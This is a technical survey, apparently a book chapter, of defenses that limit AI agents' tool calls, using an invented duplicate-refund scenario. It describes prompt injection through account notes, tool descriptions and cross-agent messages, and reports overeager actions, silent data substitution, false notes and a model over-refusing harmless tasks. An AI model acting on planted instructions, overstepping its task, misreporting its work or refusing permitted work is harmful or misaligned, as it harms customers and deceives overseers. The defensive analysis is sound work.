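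Planted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the program includes the line "if the account notes mention a goodwill offer, refund both charges", a customer who can get text into the notes can trigger both refunds. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tagging data doesn't protect every plan if the tags don't also follow the choices based on that data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which changing untrusted data can never alter a value the system treats as trusted. The simplest precaution is to make branches depend only on fields that outsiders can't edit.

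A fixed plan does less against overeager actions and honest mistakes. If the privileged model decides that a subscription cancellation would help, the cancellation becomes part of the plan and the interpreter will carry it out. Someone or something should therefore check the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, does this with a model checker, a program that examines every path through the plan. In its notation, two rules for the refund could be:

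$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{refund}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{list\_charges}] \qquad \mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{add\_note})$$

The left-hand rule requires the agent to list the charges before any refund, on every path. The right-hand rule requires a note after every refund. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model can try again. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. The checker assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans. It also can't guarantee that a planned note will succeed if the customer-records system is down.

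Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each with its own CaMeL plan, and switched the policies off, so the figures measure only the fixed plans.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2% |
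| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5% | 78.4%, 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. A fixed plan thus lowers completion much less for the newer models than for the older ones. It also adds very little measured protection, because the newer models already resist these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 does not prove immunity, since a large competition produced attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

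All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. The same could happen in the refund if the main agent asked a separate chat agent to "tell the account manager" whatever the account note says. The chat agent would treat the note, including anything a customer had planted there, as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix passes such text separately, as data withheld from the second agent's planner. The fix stopped the remaining attacks, but with it in place GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the ordinary tasks.

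*SecureClaw* (2026) tested Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 and let through at least 20 attacks. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who had to adapt both programs. CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. Its own developers' figures, reproduced in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), show that it completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, both sets of tests suggest that a fixed plan blocks more attacks but leaves more tasks unfinished, a trade-off that makes more sense for payments than for looking up meeting times.

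### When a model writes its own permission

In both Progent and CaMeL, the permissions that guard against misbehavior by the agent's model are written by a similar model. An attacker who can persuade the agent to make a payment might also persuade the rule-writing model to allow it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* raises this objection to Progent's rule revisions, since a tool result containing an attack could lead the model to relax the rules.

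CaMeL largely avoids the problem by writing the plan before reading any results. Progent relies on the solver. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the current rules $P$ allow, and let $P'$ be the proposed rules. A change is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. If there is one, the change counts as a widening, even if the new rules are stricter in other ways. Replacing customer 4471 with customer 4417 would therefore need approval, although the number of permitted customers stays the same. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't change its result through prompt injection.

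But a narrowing isn't necessarily correct. Suppose the current rules allow a message to anyone on Slack, and the model restricts them to the name that a lookup returned. If an attacker can alter the lookup result, the new rules could allow messages to the attacker and nobody else. The solver would still accept the change as a narrowing. The comparison therefore protects a permission only if the initial rules already limit it tightly.

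An attacker may be able to influence the initial rules through tool descriptions. Shi and He's team assume that the model sees only trusted content when it writes those rules, but that content includes tool descriptions, and outside companies may supply some of the tools. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in about 40% of AgentDojo's tool descriptions, with extra text aimed at Progent's rule-writer. Attacks on a GPT-4o agent still succeeded fairly often. A company should therefore review tool descriptions as carefully as code and recheck them whenever a supplier changes them.

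User approval is another defense if the user can understand the permission. Users can easily judge a one-sentence restatement, but they may approve a page of conditions without checking it. Review took little work in Progent's AgentDojo tests, since only 6% of revisions widened the rules. No attacks succeeded under human review, but that result assumed a reviewer who knew what to refuse. A preapproved template removes most of this reliance on the reviewer, because the model can only fill in blanks. Templates are the best default for routine work that moves money. Model-written rules suit requests too varied for a template, as long as a person approves any new write.

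### Missing details and late steps

People rarely spell out everything in a request. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that specify everything, requests that name the action but leave some values to be looked up, and requests that leave the action itself open, such as "do what the email says". Attacks succeeded much more often when the request left the action open. The refund request leaves only values open. A permission can let the agent look up missing values, but if the action is missing, a person should supply it.

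If the manager had written "refund Acme's duplicate", the permission could allow a customer search and require exactly one match. If the search finds two customers, the run should stop and show both to the manager. If she had left out the amount, the software could take it from billing's record of the charge, up to a limit set in the template. It shouldn't take the amount from an email or a note.

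Asking the user also has a risk. Ma and colleagues cite work by Sehwag and colleagues showing that agents become much easier to hijack when they are seeking clarification. It is probably safer for the orchestrator to ask the question, offer choices drawn from billing's fields, and accept an answer only from the manager.

Agents may also substitute other data for what was requested without telling anyone. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for something close, and the fixed plan continued. Similarly, a refund agent that finds no duplicate charge in March might select one from February, so the permission should require the month on each charge to match the month in the request.

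Sometimes the need for a legitimate step becomes clear only midway through a task. Billing might reject the refund because the customer's card has closed and offer an account credit instead. A CaMeL plan written without this case can't add the credit, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to such surprises. Staff can write the common cases into a template as branches. For anything else, the agent should stop and ask the manager for a new permission, because a planted instruction can look just like a late but legitimate step.

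### The refund permission in full

Duplicate charges are routine, so this permission is a template. Only the three values in its second line come from the manager's message.

```
TASK refund_duplicate
  customer = 4471, month = March, amount = $240
  EXPIRES 30 minutes after the run starts

ALLOW billing.list_charges(customer, month)      up to 3 times
  matches = unrefunded charges of exactly $240
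            for this customer, month and invoice
  REQUIRE exactly 2 matches, otherwise stop and ask
  duplicate = the later match

ALLOW records.open_account(customer)             up to 3 times
  name = the account's "account manager" field

ALLOW chat.find_user(name, staff only)           up to 3 times
  REQUIRE exactly 1 match, otherwise stop and ask
  recipient = that match

ALLOW billing.refund(duplicate.id, $240)         once
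  ONLY AFTER duplicate and recipient are known

AFTER the refund succeeds:
  ALLOW records.add_note(customer, TEXT)         once
  ALLOW chat.send(recipient, TEXT)               once

TEXT = "Refunded duplicate March charge [duplicate.id], $240."
DENY everything else
```

Reads can be retried a few times because a repeated lookup does little harm. The refund has to wait until the software has identified the account manager, so a missing or ambiguous name stops the run before any money moves. The fixed text prevents the agent from copying a planted instruction into the note or sending billing details from another account. It also makes the message rather dull, but that seems acceptable given the protection it provides.

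If the agent mistypes the customer as 4417, the first call fails. But if the manager herself typed the wrong number, and that customer also has two matching charges, every check passes. The permission also can't distinguish a duplicate charge from two legitimate $240 purchases on one invoice unless the billing system records the difference.

A version that is too wide might look like this:

```
ALLOW billing.*          for any customer, up to $500 per call
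ALLOW records.add_note   for any customer
ALLOW records.open_account, chat.find_user
ALLOW chat.send          to anyone
```

The agent can finish the task under these rules, but it can also refund both charges, cancel the subscription, message customer 4471 or refund other customers, with no limit on the total number of refunds.

The opposite mistake is to copy only what the manager asked for:

```
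ALLOW billing.refund(the charge number in the request, $240)   once
ALLOW records.add_note(4471)                                   once
ALLOW chat.send(the account manager named in the request)      once
DENY everything else
```

This permits the three writes but none of the reads, so the agent can't look up the charge number it needs to make a valid refund or the account manager's name it needs to send the message. It could still add the note, which would record a refund that never happened.

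## Enforcing the permission in the systems being called

So far, the refund permission is a file that the orchestrator checks before passing on a call. A bug in the orchestrator could skip the check, and an agent that finds a spare access token in a configuration file could bypass the orchestrator. The billing, customer records and chat systems can enforce the same limits more reliably because every write has to go through one of them. But a service can apply only the limits it receives with the call, and many services receive them as an OAuth scope.

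### What a refund scope allows

PayPal's *Apps, scopes, and credentials* lists a scope for "Process refunds". The scope doesn't specify an amount, customer or charge number, so a token with it allows an agent to refund the duplicate $240 charge, the legitimate $240 charge and any other charge the company could refund through PayPal. Stripe uses keys instead. According to its *API permissions reference*, each permission on a restricted key allows certain API requests, so a key that can create refunds can presumably refund any charge on the account. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore hold a valid token without having anyone's authority to make a particular request.

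Finer scopes wouldn't solve the problem. A company with 1,000 customers would need 500,000 scopes, one for each combination of customer and whole-dollar refund up to $500, and they still couldn't specify which charge to refund. Sharma and colleagues add that some operands don't exist yet when the user grants the scope, because they depend on what an earlier call returns.

Agents' tools often have much wider access than they need. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogs threats to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. One of its examples is a Salesforce tool that can read any record but needs only sales opportunities. Developers also give tools new scopes when they add features, and leave those scopes in place when they drop the features. An attacker who takes over an agent gets the combined access of all its tools. With the refund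 agent, an attacker could read every customer's account and send the data to anyone in chat, though neither permission looks alarming by itself.

### Narrower tokens

The easiest improvement is to use separate tokens for reading and writing. PayPal already has separate OAuth scopes for finding and refunding transactions. The orchestrator can use a read-only token while the agent looks up the duplicate charge and the account manager, then request a write token once it has both. If the account record contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the agent can't act on it during the lookups. It still can after the write token arrives, because that token doesn't restrict which refunds the agent can issue.

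Stripe's *API keys* describes how a company can treat autonomous agents' requests differently from other software's by tagging the restricted keys that agents use for work such as refunds or subscription management. The tag doesn't change what a key permits, but it automatically makes the key subject to the company's approval rules.

A more precise token specifies an action and a record. The software that issues tokens, called the *authorization server*, writes these limits into the token and signs it, so changing "customer 4471" to "customer 4417" would invalidate the signature. The token can also specify the one service that should accept it, so a billing token won't work in chat. It can expire within minutes. The orchestrator should take the customer number from its own record of the run, not from the model.

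Anyone who copies a token can usually use it, even if it is short-lived. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key and requires each request to include fresh proof that the sender holds that key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* notes that the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, where an API may well put the refund amount. The service still has to check the action, record and operands separately.

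Limits on requests also don't cover everything a call returns. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers permitted calls that return a new resource nobody authorized. Opening customer 4471's account, for example, might return a link that gives direct access to her payment settings. The paper proposes allowing the call but quarantining the new resource until a separate check admits it.

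### Putting the operands in the token

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, extend OAuth so that a token can carry operands. Their standard, also known as RFC 9396, adds a field for structured details to requests that would otherwise have only a scope. Their example of something a scope can't express is a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. For the refund, the details might look like this, with 9052 as the invented number of the duplicate charge:

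```
{
  "type": "billing_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "identifier": "9052",
  "amount": "240.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The standard defines the first three fields, and the people who run billing define the other two and decide what the type means. The authorization server must refuse any request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being silently ignored.

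Builders could easily overlook that, under the standard, an object permits every combination of the values in its lists. An object with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "charges" and "notes" allows all four combinations, including writing charges. To limit the agent to reading charges and writing notes, the orchestrator has to send two objects.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also provide no general method for deciding whether one request asks for more than another, because the fields mean different things in different APIs. In some APIs, for example, permission to write includes permission to read. Each API's developers therefore have to write the comparison themselves, whereas Progent's solver could compare old and new rules because both used the same language.

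Sharma and colleagues object that every operand must be known when the token is issued, so a task with several calls needs several authorizations. A user who has to approve each one will probably turn on automatic approval and stop reviewing the requests. The objection is strong for outside services that ask users for consent, but weaker inside one company, where the authorization server can issue tokens under a preapproved template. The orchestrator would request one token to list customer 4471's charges and, when the list comes back, a second token for charge 9052, without the manager having to approve either.

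The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would make such follow-up requests easier. A service that rejects a call for insufficient authorization details could return the missing details for the client to use in its next request. But an agent that tried to refund the wrong charge would also receive the details it needed to request permission for that refund, so the authorization server would have to compare the request with the task permission before issuing a token.

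### Rules in a separate policy engine

When a service can't read detailed tokens, a company can put a policy engine in front of it. The engine is a separate program that compares each call with written rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes one in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine evaluates every request that agents send through the platform's gateway before allowing access to the tool. The engine can't check requests that reach billing by another route, so billing should accept the agent's credentials only from the gateway.

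AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets only a user called John use a refund tool. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts under $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The mistake would do little harm, but it shows how easily a rule can differ from what its author meant.

In Cedar, the engine's policy language, a call is allowed if at least one permission matches it and no ban does, so each permission adds to what the others allow. Another example from AWS permits refunds under $1,000 without naming a user. If a company applied both rules to the same tool, John could refund $999, and so could anyone else with access to the gateway. As in Progent, a cap is safer when written as a ban on larger amounts.

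A rule in AgentCore can use the call's input parameters and information about the caller, but not the results of earlier calls, as AWS's *Schema constraints* explains. It can check that a refund doesn't exceed $240, but it can't work out which charge is the duplicate. Fields from the OAuth token count as information about the caller, however, so the token could supply the answer. With the names shortened, a rule for all refunds might be:

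```
permit (principal, action == refund_charge, resource == billing_gateway)
when {
  principal.hasTag("charge_id") &&
  context.input.charge_id == principal.getTag("charge_id")
};
```

The amount needs a similar condition. Staff can then review and test one permanent rule, while the token supplies the values for each task.

### The same call under four kinds of authorization

Tural Hagverdiyev's tests in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, where fixed lists of permissions stopped every harmful call, measure how well services contain an agent that has already decided to make one. Each scenario starts with a harmless task involving files, calendars, mail or payments. The model makes a call to fetch some content, and the content includes a planted instruction. Hagverdiyev then freezes the model's next request and submits it, with the same action, resource and arguments, under four conditions,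 resetting the data each time:

- a broad token with no limits on actions or resources
- a scoped token that lists the permitted actions and resources
- a scoped token with a DPoP proof
- a scoped token whose contents go to Open Policy Agent (OPA), an external policy engine

Without freezing, the model might ask to delete a file in one run and to read it in the next, and the difference could look like an effect of the token. Hagverdiyev counts a call as harmful only if two things are true:

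$$\text{harmful} = \mathbb{1}[\text{request is outside the permission}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{service executes it}]$$

The service can change only the second factor. The right-hand column of the table shows what the models did when a service refused their request and they got one more turn.

| Model | Harmful calls, broad token | Harmful calls, all scoped conditions | Safe next step after a refusal, scoped token |
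|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their permissions, and the services executed 1,649 of them under the broad token. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so Hagverdiyev doesn't count them as stopped by scoping. He also says that a correctly enforced permission list should reduce the number executed to zero, as his did. This result confirms that his services worked as designed, and that the same models would have done real damage without the list. Adding DPoP and OPA couldn't reduce the number further, and the scenarios didn't test the other threats those controls are meant to address, such as a stolen token.

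A "safe next step" could be a permitted call that worked or no call at all, so a model that gave up also counts as safe. The main experiment doesn't check whether any model finished its task. A smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks did, but only with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a planted instruction in the data, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under a broad token and in none of 24 under a scoped one. The model completed its task in five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs, and it never completed the one refund task.

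The added delay was small compared with the time a language model usually takes to choose its next call. The median request took about 2 milliseconds with a broad or scoped token and between 14 and 24 milliseconds with OPA, depending on the model. DPoP requests were the fastest, at 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds, probably because the service checked the scope first and could refuse a call before verifying its proof. The tests ran on one machine, and a policy engine elsewhere on a network would take longer.

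A larger model than these five might make fewer harmful requests or respond better to a refusal, but the zeros don't depend on model size, because the service refuses the same request whichever model makes it. They do depend on the company listing the right permissions, because the service enforces the list even where it is wrong.

### Having the authorization server judge intent

For requests too varied for a template, the authorization server could decide which tools a task needs. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues at Cisco propose this in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (2026). In their system, software placed between the agent's application and everything it communicates with uses a language model to summarize the user's task from the conversation. The authorization server then uses a model to compare this summary with the requested tool's name and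 description, and grants the scope only if the tool fits the task.

In the refund case, the server should grant the scope for refunds and refuse the scope for canceling subscriptions, since the manager's request doesn't require a cancellation. But the matching model isn't given the call's operands, so the refund scope would let the agent refund the legitimate charge as well as the duplicate.

The software in the middle also runs five checks that don't use a model, mainly to catch an application that misrepresents what the agent decided. For example, if the model asks for an account balance and the application sends a transfer instead, the software blocks the call. It also blocks calls with altered operands, as well as results that the application changed before passing them back to the model. These checks wouldn't catch a mistake by the agent, because they don't test whether the model's own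 request is correct.

El Helou and colleagues tested four models on requests and conversations that each led to one tool. Depending on the model and the test, the matcher wrongly approved between 1% and 20% of irrelevant tools and wrongly refused up to 10% of relevant ones. The hardest cases were longer conversations in which an assistant had secret instructions to use the wrong tool while appearing helpful. In these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 10% of the irrelevant tools and Claude Opus 4.6 approved 20%. The researchers conclude that such checks aren't yet enough on their own for high-stakes work over many steps.

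The tests also don't cover text that an attacker plants in the results of earlier calls. This is a likely weakness because the summary can draw on those results. Every test conversation stopped at the first call, before there were any results. A company that adopts the proposal could generate the summary from the user's messages alone. It should also allow the matcher to remove scopes from a fixed list but not add any, so that a wrong approval never gives an agent more than the list allows.

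### PAuth: each service works out the call it expects

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of OAuth scopes, also derives permissions from the task, but it checks the operands too. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and each service receives a copy.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program.
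3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the call this service should receive, including any conditions. Sharma and colleagues call the result a *slice*.
4. The agent works however it likes. Whenever a service returns a value, it puts the value in a signed *envelope* together with the expression that produced it.
5. When a call arrives, the service verifies the attached envelopes, calculates what each operand should be, and compares the results with the actual operands.
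6. If they match, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the user has to approve or reject that exact call.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. With $b$ as the balance, Chase derives this expectation:

$$\text{transfer}\left(\text{her Chase account},\ \text{Citi},\ \tfrac{b}{4}\right)\quad \text{only if } b > 1000$$

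The agent asks Citi for the balance and receives a signed envelope containing 1,200 and the expression "balance of her Citi account". When the agent requests a transfer, Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and divides it by four to get 300. A payment of $300 to Citi goes through. If a planted instruction makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to someone called John, Chase asks the user about it. The agent can't get around the check by inventing a balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

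For the duplicate charge, billing could derive the following slice from the manager's message, assuming that it lists the newest charges first:

```
let charges   = billing.list_charges(4471, "March")
let matches   = filter(charges, amount == 240 and not refunded)
let duplicate = first(matches)
assert len(matches) == 2
billing.refund(duplicate.id, 240)
```

Suppose the list contains charges 9052 and 9047, both for $240. A refund of $240 on 9052 matches the slice. A refund on 9047 doesn't, so the manager would have to approve it. A token that names only the action and the customer would have allowed that refund without approval. If billing returned only one March charge, no refund would match.

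The manager would probably have to approve the other two writes, the message and the account note, unless her request gave their exact wording. Chat can derive the message's recipient from the account manager's name in a signed envelope from customer records, but it can't predict the wording. PAuth represents anything a language model composes with a placeholder that matches no value.

As the paper describes them, PAuth's rules also have no counter, so an agent that repeats the same transfer with the same envelopes would apparently pass the check again. A billing system would normally reject a second refund of the same charge, but a bank has no reason to assume that a second $300 payment is a mistake. PAuth therefore needs a separate counter, as Progent does.

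### What the PAuth tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, their extension of AgentDojo. AuthBench has 100 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. For each task, they replayed the correct calls and then tried adversarial ones with a changed amount or recipient, an unneeded tool or a skipped condition. They tried 634 adversarial calls in total.

PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without asking the user when they were fully specified, and 71 when they kept their original wording. The other 29 left out details or pointed to information stored elsewhere, so the user had to approve at least one call. One of them asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob. The fully specified version gives her name, her email address and the two channels. The 71 include five shopping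 tasks that the researchers wrote to be complete from the start. Of the 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 66 (about 69%) needed no approval as originally worded. The manager's refund request, which doesn't say which of the two charges is the duplicate, resembles some of the 29 that did.

PAuth "blocked" all 634 adversarial calls with either wording, which in the paper means that it asked the user about them. Whether those calls would have gone through depends on the user's answers, which the researchers didn't test. A user who expected to pay $300 could easily approve a request for $301 by mistake. Still, asking only about mismatches means far fewer questions for the user than asking about every call, since 44 of the tasks need at least three calls.

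Because the researchers replayed prepared calls, the 100% figure doesn't show how often a live agent's calls would match the expected ones. In one banking task, the expected call includes the subject line "Refund". An agent that wrote "Returning your money" would presumably trigger a question, even if the payment was correct.

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. An agent can fill in missing details and submit the revised text for the user's signature, with the additions highlighted. This reduces the need for questions later, but it also creates a new way for planted text to change the task. If an attacker's email address ends up in the revision and the user doesn't notice, every service will treat it as part of the task.

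Each service also needs its own model and has to pay for it. The average cost was $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. Since every service receives the full text, an outside chat provider would learn about customer 4471's billing problem. A company can instead run the checks in a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and forwards only approved calls. Billing and chat then need no changes, but the protection depends entirely on the proxy. The proxy is more realistic for now, because a company can't make its suppliers adopt a research prototype.

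Sharma and colleagues argue that a service's model is safe from prompt injection because it doesn't read outside data. But it does read the tool descriptions of every connected service, and Shi, Wang and colleagues attacked Progent through such descriptions. Sharma and colleagues also expect translation mistakes to cause unneeded questions, since wrong code is unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. That is convincing for a mistake in an account number. But if billing's model and the agent both misread the manager's message to mean that both charges are wrong, the agent's two refund calls will match the code from billing's model, and no question will be raised.

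### Wrong values inside the permitted range

The invented refund example has four ways to go wrong. This table shows how the mechanisms would handle them, assuming that each has the right values for the task:

| Mechanism | Cancels the subscription | Refunds other customers | Refunds both charges | Messages the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scopes for the task's three writes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
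| Tokens that name the customer and the message recipient | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Rich Authorization Requests that name the charge and the recipient | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| PAuth | Manager decides | Manager decides | Manager decides | Manager decides |

Every row still allows calls that are within the permitted range but wrong for the task, such as a $499 refund under a $500 cap, or a second copy of a correct call under a fixed list of actions and records. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw a model make the same legitimate payment twice. The scoped token allowed both payments because a fixed list doesn't record what has already happened. He then tried a version that counted payments, but no run reached the limit, so the trial provides no evidence about how well counting works.

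PAuth permits a much narrower range of values, but that range can still include a wrong one. In the banking task with the "Refund" subject line, the user wants to return $10 that she just received from a friend. The bank's slice searches her ten most recent transactions, takes the first incoming payment of exactly $10 and permits a refund to its sender, without checking that the sender is the friend. If a colleague also paid her $10 that day, the money could go to the colleague, and every value would still have a valid signature.

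A signature shows where a value came from, but not whether it is right. Suppose customer 4471's account manager left the company last week and nobody updated the record. The customer records service would sign the old name, chat would find the matching user, and the message would go to someone who no longer handles the account. If customers can edit a field, they can enter a false value, and the service will sign that too.

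Free text is even harder to restrict. A token can limit the agent to adding one note to customer 4471's account, but it can't ensure that the note is true. Unless the note's wording is fixed, the agent could write that it refunded $240 when the billing system had rejected the refund, and the customer records system would accept the note.

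## Checking each call against the task with a model

Catching a false account note requires comparing it with what happened during the run. A company can do this with a *checking model*, a separate model placed between the agent and its tools to judge whether each proposed call fits the task. When the agent proposes a call, the orchestrator holds it and sends the checking model the user's request, the action and its operands, usually with some record of the earlier steps. The checking model returns a verdict, often with a reason, and the orchestrator then makes or withholds the call. Unlike Cisco's matching model, the checking model judges the finished call, including its operands.

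Such a check can handle requests that nobody wrote a template for. But it can also stop a call the task needs (a *false block*) or let an off-task call through (a *miss*). How often each error happens depends heavily on how the developer words the question and how much of the run the model reads.

### Microsoft's Task Adherence

Microsoft offers the check as a service, separate from its evaluator of the same name. katelynrothney announced it in October 2025 as "coming soon to public preview". According to Microsoft, a request contains the name and description of each of the agent's tools and the messages of the run so far, including the call the agent proposes. The service returns a true-or-false flag, `taskRiskDetected`, and, if the flag is true, a sentence explaining why. Because there is no score, a developer can't set a stricter threshold for issuing refunds than for adding notes.

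In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much data she has used this month, and the agent prepares to call a tool that changes her data plan. The service flags the call because she asked only for information. In another, a user asks for an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent writes it and prepares to send it. The service flags this too, because the user never told the agent to send anything. The second case is more debatable, because some people who ask for an email to a client expect the agent to send it.

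Microsoft says the service detects improper tool inputs, but in every misaligned example in this documentation, the agent picks the wrong tool. No example shows an agent calling the right tool with the wrong input, such as refunding the legitimate charge.

The service accepts at most 100,000 characters and returns an error for anything longer. Years of emails on a customer's account could push a run over the limit, as could an attacker who pads a record with text, so the orchestrator should treat an error as a block. Microsoft has tested the service on English text and warns that quality may vary in other languages. The request format has roles for the user, the assistant and tools but none for the system prompt, although katelynrothney's post describes a check against both the developer's and the user's instructions. A company that keeps its refund rules in the system prompt should test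 whether the service takes them into account.

In Foundry, Task Adherence is one of the controls that a developer can put in a *guardrail*, a named set of controls attached to a model or an agent. Microsoft explains that Foundry can scan an agent's run at four points: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. When it detects a risk in an agent's run, it can only annotate and block. A developer who would rather log the mismatch or send it to a person would presumably have to call the service directly and handle the flag in the orchestrator. An agent's guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail, so a control set only on the model doesn't apply to that agent.

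As of June 2026, Microsoft still labeled both Task Adherence and agent guardrails as previews. Neither the documentation nor the announcement gives error rates, so buyers have to use their own calls to measure how many wrongful refunds the service would catch and how many proper ones it would stop.

### Does the call help?

The idea of judging calls by the task, and not by whether they look harmful, goes back at least to December 2024 and *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024). In this system, a model extracts every instruction from each message, including any hidden in a tool result. It then scores how much each instruction or proposed call contributes to each thing the user asked for, from 0 to 1. If $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of call $i$ to user request $j$, the system blocks the call when

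$$\sum_j c_{ij} = 0$$

A call that checks which rooms are free scores high if the user wants to book a meeting room. A search of recent files gets a medium score if the user wants to share a budget but hasn't said where the file is. When the system blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the user's goals.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both agent and checker. Under the strongest attack, the share of successful injections fell from 47.7% to 2.1%. The share of user tasks completed rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker can continue the user's task. Protection was weakest in the banking tasks, where 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the check could do better.

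A threshold of zero lets many overeager actions pass. For example, canceling customer 4471's subscription would prevent another double charge, so a model could reasonably score the cancellation 0.1, which is above the threshold.

Meta's AlignmentCheck is more openly lenient. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an experimental check that compares each step with the user's original goal. Its prompt tells the checking model to pass actions that are related to the goal but not directly aligned with it, and to pass anything doubtful. That suits its main purpose of catching hijacked agents. In one of the prompt's examples, a user wants a summary of renewable energy news and the agent opens her private notes. But AlignmentCheck would probably allow a second refund or a canceled subscription after a billing complaint, because both are related to the complaint.

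With the Llama 4 Maverick model as the checker, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of hijackings on Meta's own test set and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. On recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, it lowered the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9% and the share of completed tasks from 47.7% to 43.1%. The true share of successful attacks may be higher than 2.9%, because Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the check flagged the run at any point, even if money had already been sent.

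Smaller checking models also stopped attacks, but they blocked so much legitimate work that they were of little use. Their explanations could also be wrong even when they flagged a call correctly. In one published run, text planted in a shopping result made the agent list the user's saved apartments. A one-billion-parameter model flagged the call but attributed it to a failed product search. A reviewer who read only that explanation might well have dismissed the flag.

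### Did the user authorize it?

The classifier in auto mode, the control for Anthropic's coding agent, applies a stricter test than whether a call is related to the user's goal. The user must have authorized the call. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix. The classifier checks each call against more than twenty default block rules, then looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. It also has to judge what a call would actually do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

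File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Other calls go through one or two stages, both running on Sonnet 4.6 in the March version. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and errs toward blocking. If it flags a call, the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic measured the results with and without this second stage:

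| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but roughly triples the misses. It can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed. A company could use the second stage only for some tools, such as notes and messages. If refunds are a small share of an agent's calls, staff might be able to review every refund the first stage flags.

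With a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 11% of 30-call runs would contain at least one false block, assuming that every call goes to the classifier and false blocks are independent.

These are Anthropic's own figures, from coding work. The 10,000 real calls came from its employees, and 52 overeager actions are too few to estimate the 17% precisely. Software commands are also probably easier to classify than refunds, because a command to delete a remote branch is visibly destructive, while a wrongful refund differs from a proper one only by a number.

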